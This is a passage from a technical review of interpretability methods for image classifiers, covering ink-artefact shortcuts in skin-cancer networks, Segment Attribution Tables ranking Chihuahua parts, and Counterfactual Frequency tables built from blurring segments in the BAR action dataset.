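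### Which diagnoses had salient ink

If ink is equally common in every class, a network should treat it much the same way in each. Pfau and colleagues therefore measured how much the average ink saliency varied between the seven diagnoses. The variance was 0.007 for the biased network and 0.003 for the rebalanced one. This difference is in the expected direction but was not statistically significant (P = 0.33).

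The test was unlikely to detect a moderate difference. Its reported values are consistent with a comparison of seven class averages with seven others. With so few numbers, one variance must be nearly six times the other for the standard test of two variances to find a significant difference, and here the ratio was about 2.3.

The pattern also depended on how the score was computed. With the top-pixel count, Grad-CAM still separated the biased network from the other two, but the competitive method gave all three networks similar ink saliency.

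They also checked whether ink saliency predicted mistakes. They ranked the validation photographs by ink saliency and measured accuracy as they added photographs with progressively more of it. For most diagnoses, accuracy fell almost steadily (Kendall's τ = −0.889, where −1 means that it falls at every step). For melanoma and seborrheic keratosis, it rose (τ = 0.806). Both trends had P < 0.0001, but these P-values are probably too small because each group of photographs contained all the earlier ones, so the points were not independent.

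Pfau and colleagues inferred that ink made the network more likely to predict melanoma or seborrheic keratosis, which would improve accuracy when the lesion was one of the two and reduce it otherwise. But photographs of both diagnoses contained ink less often than average, so a network that had learned only these rates would be slightly less likely to predict either one when ink was present. The accuracy figures came from networks trained on a larger set that included 8,000 newer photographs, and the rates in that set may have been different.

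Their tentative explanation is that ink looks like dark skin pigment. If so, equalising the ink rates would not be enough, because the network would still confuse the two.

No score did well on every check. The top-pixel count with the competitive method best predicted the biased network's mistakes over the whole validation set, but this was the combination that had failed to separate the biased network from the others. Two of the four combinations of method and score didn't predict mistakes at all.

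### Blanking out the lesion

Pfau and colleagues tested whether predictions would stay the same without the lesion, which saliency scores don't show. They replaced every pixel outside the ink mask with the photograph's average colour, leaving ink on a plain background. The biased network kept its original prediction for 52 per cent of the images. The rebalanced network switched to "Other" for 79 per cent, so it kept its prediction for at most 21 per cent.

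This adds an intervention to the earlier attributions. For about half the images, the biased network gave the same diagnosis without the lesion. "Other" is also a more sensible answer to a picture without a lesion, and Pfau and colleagues treat it as a refusal to diagnose.

But the test doesn't show that the networks rely on ink, because it keeps the ink and changes everything else. A network might give the same diagnosis to every plain picture, and photographs that already had that diagnosis would then keep it with or without ink. Running the networks on plain pictures without ink would show whether this happens. The average colour may also carry a little information about the skin and the lesion. In addition, a plain picture with pen strokes is unlike anything in the training data.

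They also trained a network from scratch on the blanked pictures. Its accuracy was 28 per cent, no better than always choosing the most common diagnosis. The shape and colour of the ink therefore seem to carry little information about the disease, and the biased network's stable predictions were not evidence that it had learned something useful from them.

### The same moles with and without ink

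A direct way to test the influence of ink is to compare images of the same lesion with and without it. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) photographed 130 lesions before and after marking the skin with gentian violet, a surgical dye. The images were dermoscopic, which means doctors take them through a skin microscope. The classifier was a network approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 images.

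Of the 107 benign moles, the network wrongly classified 17 as melanoma without ink and 58 with it. Its specificity, the share of benign moles it classified correctly, fell from 84.1 to 45.8 per cent. It detected 22 of the 23 melanomas without ink and all 23 with it, because ink raised melanoma scores in general. Since the lesions were the same with and without ink, this is strong evidence that the network relied on the ink.

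Cropping the marked photographs closely around the lesion reduced the false alarms to three, fewer than in the unmarked photographs. Cropping also removes surroundings other than the ink, so some of the improvement must come from something besides removing the ink.

Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink may have been especially common on melanomas in the network's training data. Pfau and colleagues give a different explanation, and in their data melanomas had less ink than average. Neither team tested its explanation directly.

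The same Heidelberg research group later supplied images for work on other artefacts (marks that come from taking the photograph rather than from the skin). *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) used a set of the group's photographs with rulers added electronically, which allows the same kind of paired comparison for rulers.

### A score without a reference point

Hinns and Martens object that a single global saliency value is hard to interpret. A value of 15 for ink could be high or low, because it depends on the saliency method, the dataset and the classifier. The value is more meaningful when compared with another, such as a score of 5 for ink in a second network under the same conditions, or a score of 5 for the lesion in the first network. Pfau and colleagues compared networks, and their normalised values also compare ink with the average pixel, but they didn't report a score for the lesion.

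Expressing the score as a percentage doesn't solve the problem. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, measure the share of all relevance that falls inside an artefact's mask. In one experiment they added a black circular border, like the view through a microscope, to 20 per cent of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin images. They trained a ResNet50 on the altered dataset and added the border to every test image. Accuracy fell from 87 to 28 per cent, and the rate of false melanoma diagnoses rose from 2 to 85 per cent.

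One of their corrections suppresses the border's signal in an inner layer when the border seems to be present. It raised accuracy on the bordered images to 60 per cent, but 42 per cent of the relevance was still inside the mask. The network may still have relied on the border, or the mask may have covered much of the picture. Interpreting the 42 per cent requires comparing it with the mask's area, so the accuracy figures are easier to understand.

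Saliency methods may also highlight ink for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis. *CAMEO* (2026) reports that Grad-CAM++, a successor to Grad-CAM, consistently highlights a ruler in the corner of skin images, and attributes this to the method's strong response to sharp edges. Another possible reason is that the classifier was using the ruler, as classifiers do learn to do. But pen strokes also have sharp edges, while lesions often have soft ones, so comparing the two could overstate the ink's influence relative to the lesion's. Comparing the same ink in two networks avoids much of this problem.

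### Knowing what to look for

The other limit Hinns and Martens name is that the analyst must already suspect the feature. Pfau and colleagues trained a segmentation network specifically for ink, so their method could not have revealed that a classifier was using rulers or plasters.

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are useful*, were trying to stop networks from using the coloured patches in ISIC images when they noticed that their networks had also learned to associate rulers with cancer. The networks learned this because doctors often include a ruler for scale when they think a lesion is malignant.

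Clustering is a more systematic way to arrive at such suspicions. Pahde and colleagues applied SpRAy to the melanoma images in ISIC 2019, using both pixel heatmaps and inner-layer relevance with the position removed. Photographs with rulers formed a cluster in the inner layer but were scattered across the plot of pixel heatmaps. Rulers can appear anywhere in the frame, so this result provides the evidence that the earlier comparison of layers lacked. They also found a cluster of skin markings among the benign keratoses. Ink may therefore count towards a benign diagnosis in one network and towards melanoma in another.

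Each feature on the list still has to be masked. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) used the classifier's own activations to locate skin markings, plasters and rulers, which avoids the need to draw masks by hand. These masks depend on the classifier, however, so they may miss ink that it hardly represents.

Better masks are now available for ISIC 2019. *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (2022) used labels for seven kinds of artefact, including ink, hair and gel bubbles, but these recorded only whether each was present. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) outline ink in 621 images, rulers in 3,445 and dark corners in 9,187. An analyst could use these outlines to compare the saliency of several artefacts in one classifier, which would give each score a reference point. Ink would be the hardest to measure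 separately for each diagnosis, because only 2.5 per cent of the images have it.

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) addresses both limits without saliency maps. The method takes labels for a list of concepts and divides the variation in a layer's activations among those concepts, the diagnosis and an unexplained remainder. The shares add up to one, so they can be compared across layers.

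They tested it on skin-cancer networks with a planted microscope border like the one above. As the proportion of melanoma training images with the border increased from zero to 90 per cent, the border's share of the explained variation in the final output rose from about zero to 43 per cent. In a network trained without the border, the share stayed below 1 per cent in the last two layers, even when the border was strongly correlated with melanoma in the test images. A simpler method, which measures only whether the border can be predicted from the activations, attributed up to 12 per cent to it.

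A large unexplained remainder may mean that the list lacks an important concept, but it doesn't show which one. The remainder may also be large because the network represents a listed concept in a way that the method's linear model doesn't capture.

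## Chihuahuas: ranking named parts by average influence

Segment Attribution Tables (SATs), which Hinns and Martens introduced in June 2025, score every part that a segmentation model can find by name. Unlike a single score for ink, these scores can be compared with one another. In the main example, the eyes had the most influence on a network's recognition of Chihuahuas. That result depends heavily on how the method treats parts that are large, that overlap or that the segmentation model misses.

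### The table for one photograph

A SAT combines a saliency map $A$, which has a score $A_{x,y}$ for each pixel, with a set of named masks $(k_1, M_1), \dots, (k_n, M_n)$. The mask $M_i$ is 1 at the pixels of the part called $k_i$ and 0 everywhere else. The mean attribution of the part is

$$\bar a_i = \frac{\sum_{x,y} M_{i,x,y}\,A_{x,y}}{\sum_{x,y} M_{i,x,y}}.$$

The numerator adds up the scores inside the mask, and the denominator counts the mask's pixels. Pfau and colleagues used the same average for ink. Hinns and Martens compute it for every part and rank the parts by its absolute value, $|\bar a_i|$, with rank 1 for the largest. The table also lists each mask's size, position and total attribution.

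Here is an invented photograph with four parts:

| Part | Pixels | Total attribution | Mean attribution | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 200 | 180 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Nose | 300 | 150 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Head | 4,000 | 800 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Body | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 4 |

Ranks make photographs comparable even if one saliency map's scores are ten times as high as another's. But they don't show how far apart the parts' scores are. The eyes and nose would have the same ranks with means of 0.51 and 0.50 as they do with 0.9 and 0.5.

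The order also depends on ranking by the mean, which moves small parts with concentrated scores up the list. Ranking by total attribution would favour large parts, putting the body first with 1,000 and the eyes third with 180. Hinns and Martens record both but rank by the mean.

The method averages the pixel scores within a part before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative scores cancel. Suppose an ear has 200 pixels at +0.6 and 200 at −0.6. Its mean is 0, so it ranks last, although every pixel had considerable influence. Taking absolute values first would give it a score of 0.6 and second place in the table above. Hinns and Martens chose to average first so that a part whose pixels agree in sign ranks above one with mixed, noisy signs.

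The absolute value also removes the direction of the influence. A tongue with a mean of −0.6 gets the same rank as one with +0.6, even though the first makes "Chihuahua" less likely. *Aggregated Attributions for Explanatory Analysis of 3D Segmentation Models* (2024), which similarly averages attributions by region, mentions summing positive and negative scores separately as an option. A SAT with a column for each sum would show that the ear contains strong evidence in both directions.

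### Combining photographs

To summarise a class, Hinns and Martens put the tables of all its photographs together and average by name. The difficulty is that most photographs lack some of the parts. Suppose there are $N$ photographs and the segmentation model finds part $k$ in $N_k$ of them. Relative aggregation averages only over those $N_k$ photographs, while absolute aggregation counts the part as 0 in the rest:

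$$\text{relative}_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{j\,:\,k \text{ found}} |\bar a_k^{(j)}|, \qquad \text{absolute}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j\,:\,k \text{ found}} |\bar a_k^{(j)}|.$$

The absolute value is therefore the relative value multiplied by the share of photographs in which the model found the part.

The choice between relative and absolute aggregation can change which part ranks first. Suppose the eyes score 0.9 in two of three photographs and are missing from the third, while the head scores 0.7 in all three. Relative aggregation averages only over the photographs where a part appears, so the eyes rank first with 0.9 against 0.7. Absolute aggregation counts a missing part as 0, so the eyes average (0.9 + 0.9 + 0) / 3 = 0.6 and the head ranks first.

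Relative aggregation shows how influential a part is when the segmentation model finds it. This helps with rare features, but the average may be based on very few photographs. Absolute aggregation describes the class as a whole. A zero for the eyes is reasonable if the dog has its back to the camera, since they can't have influenced the classifier. The zero is wrong if the eyes are visible but the segmentation model missed them, and a SAT doesn't distinguish between these cases.

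### Twelve parts of a Chihuahua

For the main experiment, Hinns and Martens used VGG16 with the ready-made weights from the software library TensorFlow. They say these weights were trained on ImageNet-21k, which has 21,841 classes, but this is almost certainly a mistake. TensorFlow's standard VGG16 weights cover 1,000 classes, and the reference they cite for the dataset describes the ImageNet competition, which also had 1,000. The error doesn't affect the scores, but it matters slightly for the interpretation, because Hinns and Martens call a focus on the face logical for picking a Chihuahua out of 21,841 classes. The argument still works with 1,000 classes, since more than a hundred of them are dog breeds.

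Hinns and Martens chose 100 photographs of Chihuahuas and left out any that were mislabelled, had a subject more prominent than the Chihuahua, or had an ambiguous subject, such as a Chihuahua with a feather boa (another ImageNet class). ChatGPT proposed twelve parts likely to be typical of the class, and they edited the list to remove anything too abstract or too hard to detect. They then used DINO-X, a segmentation model that accepts free-text prompts, to search each photograph for the twelve parts.

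Finally, they widened every mask by two pixels, because saliency maps tend to score highest at the edges of parts and the masks were often slightly too small. This affects small parts much more than large ones. An eye 10 pixels square grows from 100 to 196 pixels, so almost half of the widened "eye" is fur or eyelid, while a body 100 pixels square grows by only 8 per cent.

| Part | Photographs in which DINO-X found it | Mean rank when found | Mean rank over all 100 |
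|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 99 | 2.24 | 2.30 |
| Nose | 96 | 2.92 | 3.18 |
| Ears | 98 | 3.56 | 3.68 |
| Head | 88 | 5.12 | 5.61 |
| Legs | 55 | 4.29 | 6.52 |
| Body | 73 | 5.52 | 6.55 |
| Feet | 39 | 4.33 | 7.41 |
| Tail | 37 | 4.05 | 7.45 |
| Teeth | 26 | 2.65 | 7.78 |
| Tongue | 14 | 2.93 | 8.67 |
| Muzzle | 7 | 4.43 | 9.28 |
| Claws | 1 | 3.00 | 9.61 |

Hinns and Martens base their conclusions on the last column, where the eyes rank first and the head and its features take the next three places. In the column for photographs in which DINO-X found the part, the eyes are still first, but the teeth rise from ninth to second and the head falls from fourth to eleventh.

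To see which differences were unlikely to be due to chance, they compared the parts in pairs with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test takes the difference between two parts in each photograph, ranks the differences by size and checks whether the larger ones mostly favour the same part. Twelve parts make 66 pairs, so at the usual 5 per cent threshold about three pairs would appear to differ even if none did. The Holm correction guards against this with stricter thresholds, starting at 0.05/66 for the smallest P-value.

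Hinns and Martens report no significant difference between the ears and the head. This is odd, because the average ranks of these two parts are almost two places apart, while those of the nose and ears are only half a place apart. Hinns and Martens may have meant the nose and the ears.

It is also unclear which saliency method produced these numbers. The caption attributes them to Deep Taylor decomposition, but the paper's appendix lists exactly the same numbers under LRP-Z, the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation, and different numbers under Deep Taylor. At least one of the labels must be wrong. The top four parts are the same in both sets of numbers, and in the same order, so the main finding doesn't depend on which method was used.

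### Fire engines and zebras

Hinns and Martens repeated the procedure with 100 fire engines and 100 zebras, using a new list of twelve parts for each. For fire engines, the wheels came first with a mean rank of 3.20, ahead of the windows (4.51), the cabin (4.55), the bumper (5.56) and the logo (5.66). DINO-X found wheels in 95 of the photographs but a siren in only 21, which put the siren seventh. But in those 21 photographs, the siren had a mean rank of 2.52, better than any other part.

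The zebra parts were closer together in average place. The ears came first at 4.75, and the head, nose, eyes, legs and mane were all within one place of them. The stripes came eighth at 6.26, although DINO-X found them in 85 photographs, more than any other part. When each part was averaged only over the photographs that contained it, the hooves came first and the stripes tenth.

Stripes more likely rank low for zebras because the ranking uses the mean than because the network makes little use of them. A mask for "stripes" probably covers most of the animal, so the average includes many low-scoring pixels along with the high-scoring ones. The total attribution of the stripes may well have been among the highest, but the published rankings don't include totals.

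### How much of the ranking comes from detection

Hinns and Martens warn that their rankings depend strongly on segmentation and that parts DINO-X finds more often tend to rank higher. Readers can calculate the size of this effect from the published figures.

According to the paper, a part that DINO-X doesn't find in a photograph ranks one place after the last part found. If it found six of the twelve parts, the other six would all rank seventh. The published averages don't fit this rule. They add up to 78 for each class, which is 1 + 2 + … + 12, so the missing parts must have shared the remaining places equally. In the same example, each would rank 9.5, the average of 7 to 12, which penalises missing parts more.

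Now suppose the saliency maps contained no information about the parts, so that the parts found in each photograph came in random order. If DINO-X found $n$ of the twelve parts, a part it found would have an average rank of $(n+1)/2$. A missing part would have $(n+13)/2$, which is always exactly six places worse. Over a whole class, a part found in a share $c$ of the photographs would have an expected mean rank of

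$$\frac{\bar n + 13}{2} - 6c,$$

where $\bar n$ is the average number of parts found per photograph. From the published counts, $\bar n$ is 6.33 for Chihuahuas, 5.00 for fire engines and 6.25 for zebras.

| Class | Part | Published mean rank | Expected from detection alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chihuahua | Eyes | 2.30 | 3.73 |
| | Nose | 3.18 | 3.91 |
| | Ears | 3.68 | 3.79 |
| | Head | 5.61 | 4.39 |
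| | Body | 6.55 | 5.29 |
| Fire engine | Wheels | 3.20 | 3.30 |
| | Windows | 4.51 | 4.56 |
| | Cabin | 4.55 | 4.68 |
| | Ladder | 6.26 | 5.88 |
| | Siren | 7.54 | 7.74 |
| Zebra | Ears | 4.75 | 5.37 |
| | Eyes | 5.32 | 6.03 |
| | Hooves | 7.02 | 7.71 |
| | Stripes | 6.26 | 4.53 |

For Chihuahuas, random saliency would also have put the eyes first and the head fourth. The published order matches the order of how often the parts were detected, except that the nose and ears are swapped, as are the legs and body. But the eyes are 1.4 places better than detection alone would put them, and the nose 0.7 places better, so both receive more attribution per pixel than most parts. The ears are almost exactly where random saliency would put them. The head is fourth only because DINO-X detected it so often, and it scores worse than a typical part.

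For fire engines, no part is more than 0.4 places from its expected rank, so the wheels' first place reflects how easy wheels are to find much more than how the network uses them. The zebra ranking is more informative. The ears, eyes, nose and hooves each rank 0.6 to 0.7 places better than expected, and the stripes rank 1.7 places worse.

The significance tests don't remove this effect. If missing parts count as zero, a part that DINO-X finds in 95 photographs will differ significantly from one it finds in 21, even if the classifier treats them alike. A fairer test would compare two parts only in photographs where DINO-X found both.

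The counts are a poor measure of how many photographs show each part. DINO-X found a nose in 96 of the Chihuahua photographs but a muzzle in only seven, although a dog with a visible nose nearly always has a visible muzzle. It found a body in only 20 of 100 zebra photographs. Most likely, DINO-X either handled these words poorly or gave the same area another label, such as "stripes".

### Six saliency methods

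Hinns and Martens also ranked the Chihuahua parts with six saliency methods: Deep Taylor, LRP-Z, LRP-ε, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. LRP-ε adds a small constant to the denominators in LRP to keep the divisions stable. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many copies of the image with random noise added.

Over all 100 photographs, the eyes came first with every method. The nose and ears shared the next two places, the head was always fourth, and the teeth, tongue, muzzle and claws always came last, in that order. Hinns and Martens caution that this agreement can be misleading, because all six rankings use the same masks. The calculation above supports this caution. The last four parts are the ones DINO-X found least often, so even six sets of random heatmaps would probably have agreed on them.

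All six methods rank the eyes better than expected, by 0.3 places with SmoothGrad and by 0.8 to 1.5 places with the other five. With SmoothGrad, no part is more than 0.4 places from its expected rank. In the photographs where DINO-X found the part, Integrated Gradients ranked the tongue above the eyes (2.50 against 2.88), though this is based on 14 photographs.

Part of the eyes' advantage could come from their size. Random positive and negative scores in a saliency map largely cancel over a big mask but less so over a small one. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, the absolute value of the mean score will typically be about seven times as large for a 200-pixel mask as for a 10,000-pixel mask, since $\sqrt{10{,}000/200} \approx 7$. Small parts such as eyes would then rank above large ones such as the body even if the map were pure noise. SmoothGrad removes much of the noise and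 gives the eyes their smallest advantage, which fits this explanation. But cancellation can't explain all of the advantage, because Deep Taylor has no negative scores to cancel and the eyes still rank more than one place higher than expected, whichever of the two sets of numbers belongs to it.

Overlapping masks also put large parts at a disadvantage. Hinns and Martens allow a pixel to belong to several masks, so the scores of the eyes also count towards the head. In the invented photograph, the eyes and nose contribute 330 of the head's total of 800. The rest of the head has 470 spread over 3,500 pixels, a mean of 0.13. Because the head's mean is an average over everything inside it, the head can never score higher than its highest-scoring piece. Its low rank therefore doesn't show that the network ignores the shape of the head.

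### What the eyes' first place supports

The eyes had the highest average influence of the twelve dog parts that Hinns and Martens had chosen beforehand. The list didn't include collars, sofas, people's hands or the background, so the table couldn't have shown whether the network used any of these to recognise Chihuahuas. This limit comes from the list rather than from SATs themselves, and Hinns and Martens included backgrounds when they looked for shortcuts in other datasets.

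The choice of photographs also favours the face. Hinns and Martens note that the dogs in ImageNet mostly look towards the camera, and they kept only clear examples of the class. The network may use the tail or body shape more when a dog faces away from the camera. A SAT could help to check this, because the photographs are easy to filter by part, but the published set has only one photograph in which DINO-X didn't find any eyes.

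They describe the result as logical behaviour for recognising a Chihuahua. That is plausible, but a ranking led by the ears or the head would have been plausible too, because Chihuahuas have unusually large ears and round heads. A comparison with other breeds would be more informative. If the eyes come first for every breed of dog, their rank does little to explain how the network tells a Chihuahua from a toy terrier. The eyes also ranked higher than expected for zebras, so either the network or the saliency methods may give extra weight to animals' eyes in general. Averaging over 100 saliency maps also doesn't show whether the maps reliably reflect the classifier at all.

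In clear photographs of Chihuahuas, the pixels that DINO-X labelled "eyes" had, on average, more attribution than those of the eleven other named parts. This doesn't establish that the network relies on the eyes, because nobody edited them and ran the network again. The network might recognise the same dogs just as well from their ears and noses. The result does make the eyes a good candidate for an editing experiment.

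### How well segmentation models find small parts

Hinns and Martens write that the weaknesses of SATs include wrong labels, missed objects and masks at the wrong level of detail, and they hope better segmentation models will help. Newer models are much better at segmenting whole objects. Carion and colleagues report that SAM 3 scored 48.8 on LVIS, a benchmark with a large vocabulary of objects, where the previous best was 38.5. They also report that it takes 30 milliseconds per image on a high-end processor. At that speed, running twelve prompts on each of 1,000 photographs, one after another, would take about six minutes.

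Parts are still much harder to segment than objects. Mehrab, Alomari and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning*, gave SAM 3 the names of parts and compared its masks with the correct ones. They measured overlap as the area the two masks share, divided by the total area they cover together.

| Benchmark | Mean overlap for SAM 3 (100 = perfect) |
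|---|---|
| Whole objects in PascalPart | 85 |
| Parts in InstructPart | 71 |
| Parts in PartImageNet | 54 |
| Parts in PascalPart | 33 |

InstructPart contains pictures chosen to show particular parts. The other two part benchmarks, PascalPart and PartImageNet, differ in how finely they divide an object. *LangHOPS* (Miao, Zaech and colleagues, 2025) notes that PascalPart labels a cat's eyes, nose and ears, while PartImageNet labels only its head, body, feet and tail. PascalPart is therefore the better guide for a table that compares the features of a Chihuahua's face.

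A mask of the right size has an overlap of 33 if it is shifted to cover only half of the part. A mean of 33 could also come from perfect masks for a third of the parts and no masks for the rest. In a SAT, shifted masks mix the scores of the eyes with those of the surrounding fur, while missing masks lower the eyes in the absolute ranking.

Mehrab and colleagues ran this comparison to show the strengths of their own model, which finds the whole object first and then looks for the part inside it. But their model also scored only 39 on PascalPart. Both models may perform worse in a SAT, because the benchmark tests only parts that are present in the picture. A SAT uses the same twelve prompts for every photograph, so the segmentation model also has to recognise when a part isn't there.

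*Fine-Grained Image-Text Correspondence with Cost Aggregation for Open-Vocabulary Part Segmentation* (2025) reports that competing models often miss small parts such as eyes, even when given the outline of the whole object. *Guided SAM* (2025) tested Grounded SAM, an older combination of a text-based detector and the first SAM, on parts of cars and found that it typically outlined the entire car. A similar mistake with a dog's eyes would be hard to notice in a SAT. In the invented photograph, an "eyes" mask that covered the whole head would score 0.2 instead of 0.9, and the eyes would fall from first place to a tie with the head.

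Unclear boundaries also cause problems. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* found that the first SAM did well when a part had a visible edge but struggled when it didn't, for example on a camel. Unlike an eye, a dog's head has no sharp outline where it meets the neck, so different models may outline it quite differently and produce different scores for it.

One remedy is to adapt SAM 3's prompts using example masks for each part, as *PartPO* (2026) did for pictures of chairs, lamps and tables. The masks improved substantially for all three, but lamps remained the most difficult, probably because many of their parts are thin or small. The method needs correct masks to learn from, and the pictures were computer renderings without surface texture, which are unlike photographs of dogs. SAM 3 also accepts a box drawn around an example, which Carion and colleagues recommend when the model misses some instances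 or the concept is rare. Drawing boxes in hundreds of photographs would take time, but checking a few dozen masks by hand would at least show how far to trust the counts.

### Vision transformers

Hinns and Martens tested SATs only on convolutional networks. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and use attention to combine information from all of them. An attention map shows how much weight the network gives to each patch. Hinns and Martens say that SATs work with any kind of heatmap, including attention maps, but nobody appears to have published a test of them on a vision transformer.

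*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) argues that attention maps give only partial and insufficient clues to a network's decision, so they would be a doubtful measure of a part's influence. It proposes a modified transformer whose prediction is a sum of contributions from individual patches. Adding up the contributions from a part's patches would then give that part's share of the prediction, but this requires replacing the classifier one wanted to explain.

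Ordinary transformers produce artefacts that convolutional networks don't. *DAVE* (2026) tries to remove them by computing attributions for many slightly shifted and noisy copies of the image, realigning the results and averaging them. The averaged map may be a cleaner input for a SAT.

A heatmap with only one score per patch can't always score small parts separately. A common type of vision transformer uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, or 256 pixels each. The two eyes in the invented photograph cover 200 pixels in total, so both could fit into a single patch with some of the nose. The eyes and that part of the nose would then get the same score, and no segmentation model could separate their influence.

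## Climbers on rock walls: counting the edits that change a prediction

Hinns and Martens introduced Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) tables in 2024, a year before SATs. The tables are built from editing experiments, which the Chihuahua ranking lacked. A segmentation model divides each photograph into named segments. A program edits one segment, runs the classifier on the edited photograph and records whether the predicted class changed. It then repeats this with the next segment, starting again from the original photograph.

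The table counts the changes by segment name. Let $c_x$ be the class that the classifier predicts for the original image $i_x$, and let $g(i_x, S)$ be its prediction after an edit to segment $S$. For $n$ images with $m_x$ segments each, the count for the name $l$ is

$$\mathrm{CoF}(l) = \sum_{x=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m_x} \mathbf{1}\big(\mathrm{label}(S_x^j) = l \ \text{ and } \ g(i_x, S_x^j) \neq c_x\big),$$

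where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Most of the published tables give percentages instead of counts, and the percentages have different denominators. Suppose 100 photographs show climbers. Rock appears in 90 of them, and blurring it changes the prediction in 30. A rope appears in 10, and blurring it changes the prediction in 6. If no other edit changes a prediction, rock accounts for 30 of the 36 counterfactuals, or 83 per cent. But blurring the rope changes the prediction in 60 per cent of the photographs that contain one, compared with only 33 per cent for rock. A share of all counterfactuals favours common segments, much as absolute aggregation does in a SAT.

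### The choice of edit

Hinns and Martens built on an earlier method that used only Gaussian blur, on the grounds that blur hardly changes the meaning of a picture. They add colour shifts and generated infill, in which an image model fills the masked area with new content, and they advise choosing the edit to suit the problem. Blur, or infill without a prompt, can remove a segment, while a colour shift or infill with a prompt can turn it into something else.

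Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it:

$$B(p) = \sum_q w(p-q)\, I(q), \qquad \sum_q w(p-q) = 1.$$

Blurring a region destroys fine texture but leaves the average colour almost unchanged. A region of a single colour changes only near its edges. Convolutional networks tend to use texture more than shape, so blurring fur may change a prediction a lot, while blurring snow or still water may change it very little.

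A test with coloured digits shows that the result depends on the edit. Hinns and Martens gave each of the ten MNIST digits its own background colour and trained a small network, which soon reached almost 100 per cent accuracy. They then changed each background to the colour of the next digit, so that a 4 had the background of a 5. The prediction changed for some images of every digit, and the background was responsible for 100 per cent of the counterfactuals because it was the only segment they edited. If they had blurred the backgrounds instead, they would probably have found almost no counterfactuals, even though the network relied on the background, because blurring a red background leaves it red.

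The coloured digits also illustrate an advantage of edits over saliency maps. A map could highlight the background, but it wouldn't show that the classifier relied on the colour.

### Six actions in six places

*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Biased Action Recognition (BAR) dataset to test methods that stop networks from learning shortcuts. Its training photographs show each of six actions in one typical environment. The test photographs show the same actions elsewhere, so climbers may be on indoor walls instead of rock.

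The photographs came from two existing collections and Google Image Search. Crowd workers sorted them by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture clearly showed fishing and whether it contained the surface of a body of water. They also drew a box around the part that revealed the place. For fishing and vaulting, the instructions required the water or sky to fill more than 90 per cent of the background, so the environment covers a large part of many training photographs.

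Hinns and Martens trained a simple convolutional network on BAR. It classified 99.43 per cent of the 1,941 training photographs correctly, but only 21.41 per cent of the 654 test photographs. A classifier that always answered "diving" would have scored 24 per cent on the test set.

They attribute the gap to shortcuts in the background, but some of it probably has another cause. Nam and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet, on the same biased photographs and reached an average of 51.85 per cent on the test set. *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (2022) also used a pretrained network for BAR, because the training set is so small. A simple network without pretraining may have memorised many of the training photographs. New photographs of climbers on rock would separate the two explanations, because a network that relied on rock would do well on them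 and one that had merely memorised its training set would not.

### Rock, and five other classes

For the CoF tables, Hinns and Martens segmented the training photographs with DETR, a model with a fixed list of 133 labels, and called any area without a label "unrecognised". They edited an image by applying a Gaussian blur to a whole segment. In one example, blurring the rock behind a climber changed the prediction from climbing to throwing.

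Segments with 21 different names produced counterfactuals for climbing. Rock accounted for 46.2 per cent of these counterfactuals, followed by tree (11.7), dirt (6.7), mountain (6.3), unrecognised (5.4) and stone wall (4.0). Every other name, including "person", accounted for less than 4 per cent. Blurring the climber therefore changed the prediction much less often than blurring the rock.

The 46.2 per cent is a share of the counterfactuals, not of the photographs. The total number of counterfactuals isn't given, but the smallest that fits all six percentages is 223, which would include 103 for rock. If that is the true total, blurring the rock changed the prediction in at most about a third of the 326 climbing photographs.

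These edits show that the network relied on something about the rock in the photographs where its prediction changed. But rock walls are large, and blurring a large area damages a picture more than blurring a small one. *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026) shows how to check for this. It reports how deleting regions from pictures affected a ResNet-50 that labels their composition, for instance as diagonal or curved. Deleting the regions that people had marked as evidence had a much larger effect than deleting random regions of the same area. Deleting too much, or the entire image, could have an even larger effect. Hinns and Martens did not compare the rock with random regions of the same area, so its size may explain part of its lead.

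Hinns and Martens list the leading segments for the other five classes in an appendix, as counts:

| Action | Typical place in training | Training photographs | Leading segments (counterfactuals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diving | Underwater | 520 | water (2), teddy bear (1), grass (1) |
| Fishing | Water surface | 163 | sea (6), river (5), tree (4) |
| Vaulting | Sky | 279 | person (7), sky (5), tree (3) |
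| Racing | Paved track | 336 | car (49), motorcycle (24), truck (18) |
| Throwing | Playing field | 317 | person (85) |

Only fishing clearly repeats the pattern seen in climbing, and that result rests on few counterfactuals. The leading segments are the vehicles for racing and the person for throwing, which are both part of the action. But blurring a person removes the texture of the clothes along with the details of the pose, so the network may have been using, say, baseball uniforms rather than recognising throwing itself. Shifting the colours or using an infill model to generate new clothes could test this.

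### Can blur remove water?

Diving is the largest class, yet its three leading segments produced only four counterfactuals in total. DETR labelled one of these segments "teddy bear", most likely in error. Taken at face value, the low count would mean that the network hardly relied on water to recognise diving.

A better explanation is that blurring can't remove water. An underwater photograph is often smooth and blue both before and after blurring. Hinns and Martens warn that blurring still water may have little effect. Waves and foam do have texture, which may be why sea and river did lead the list for fishing.

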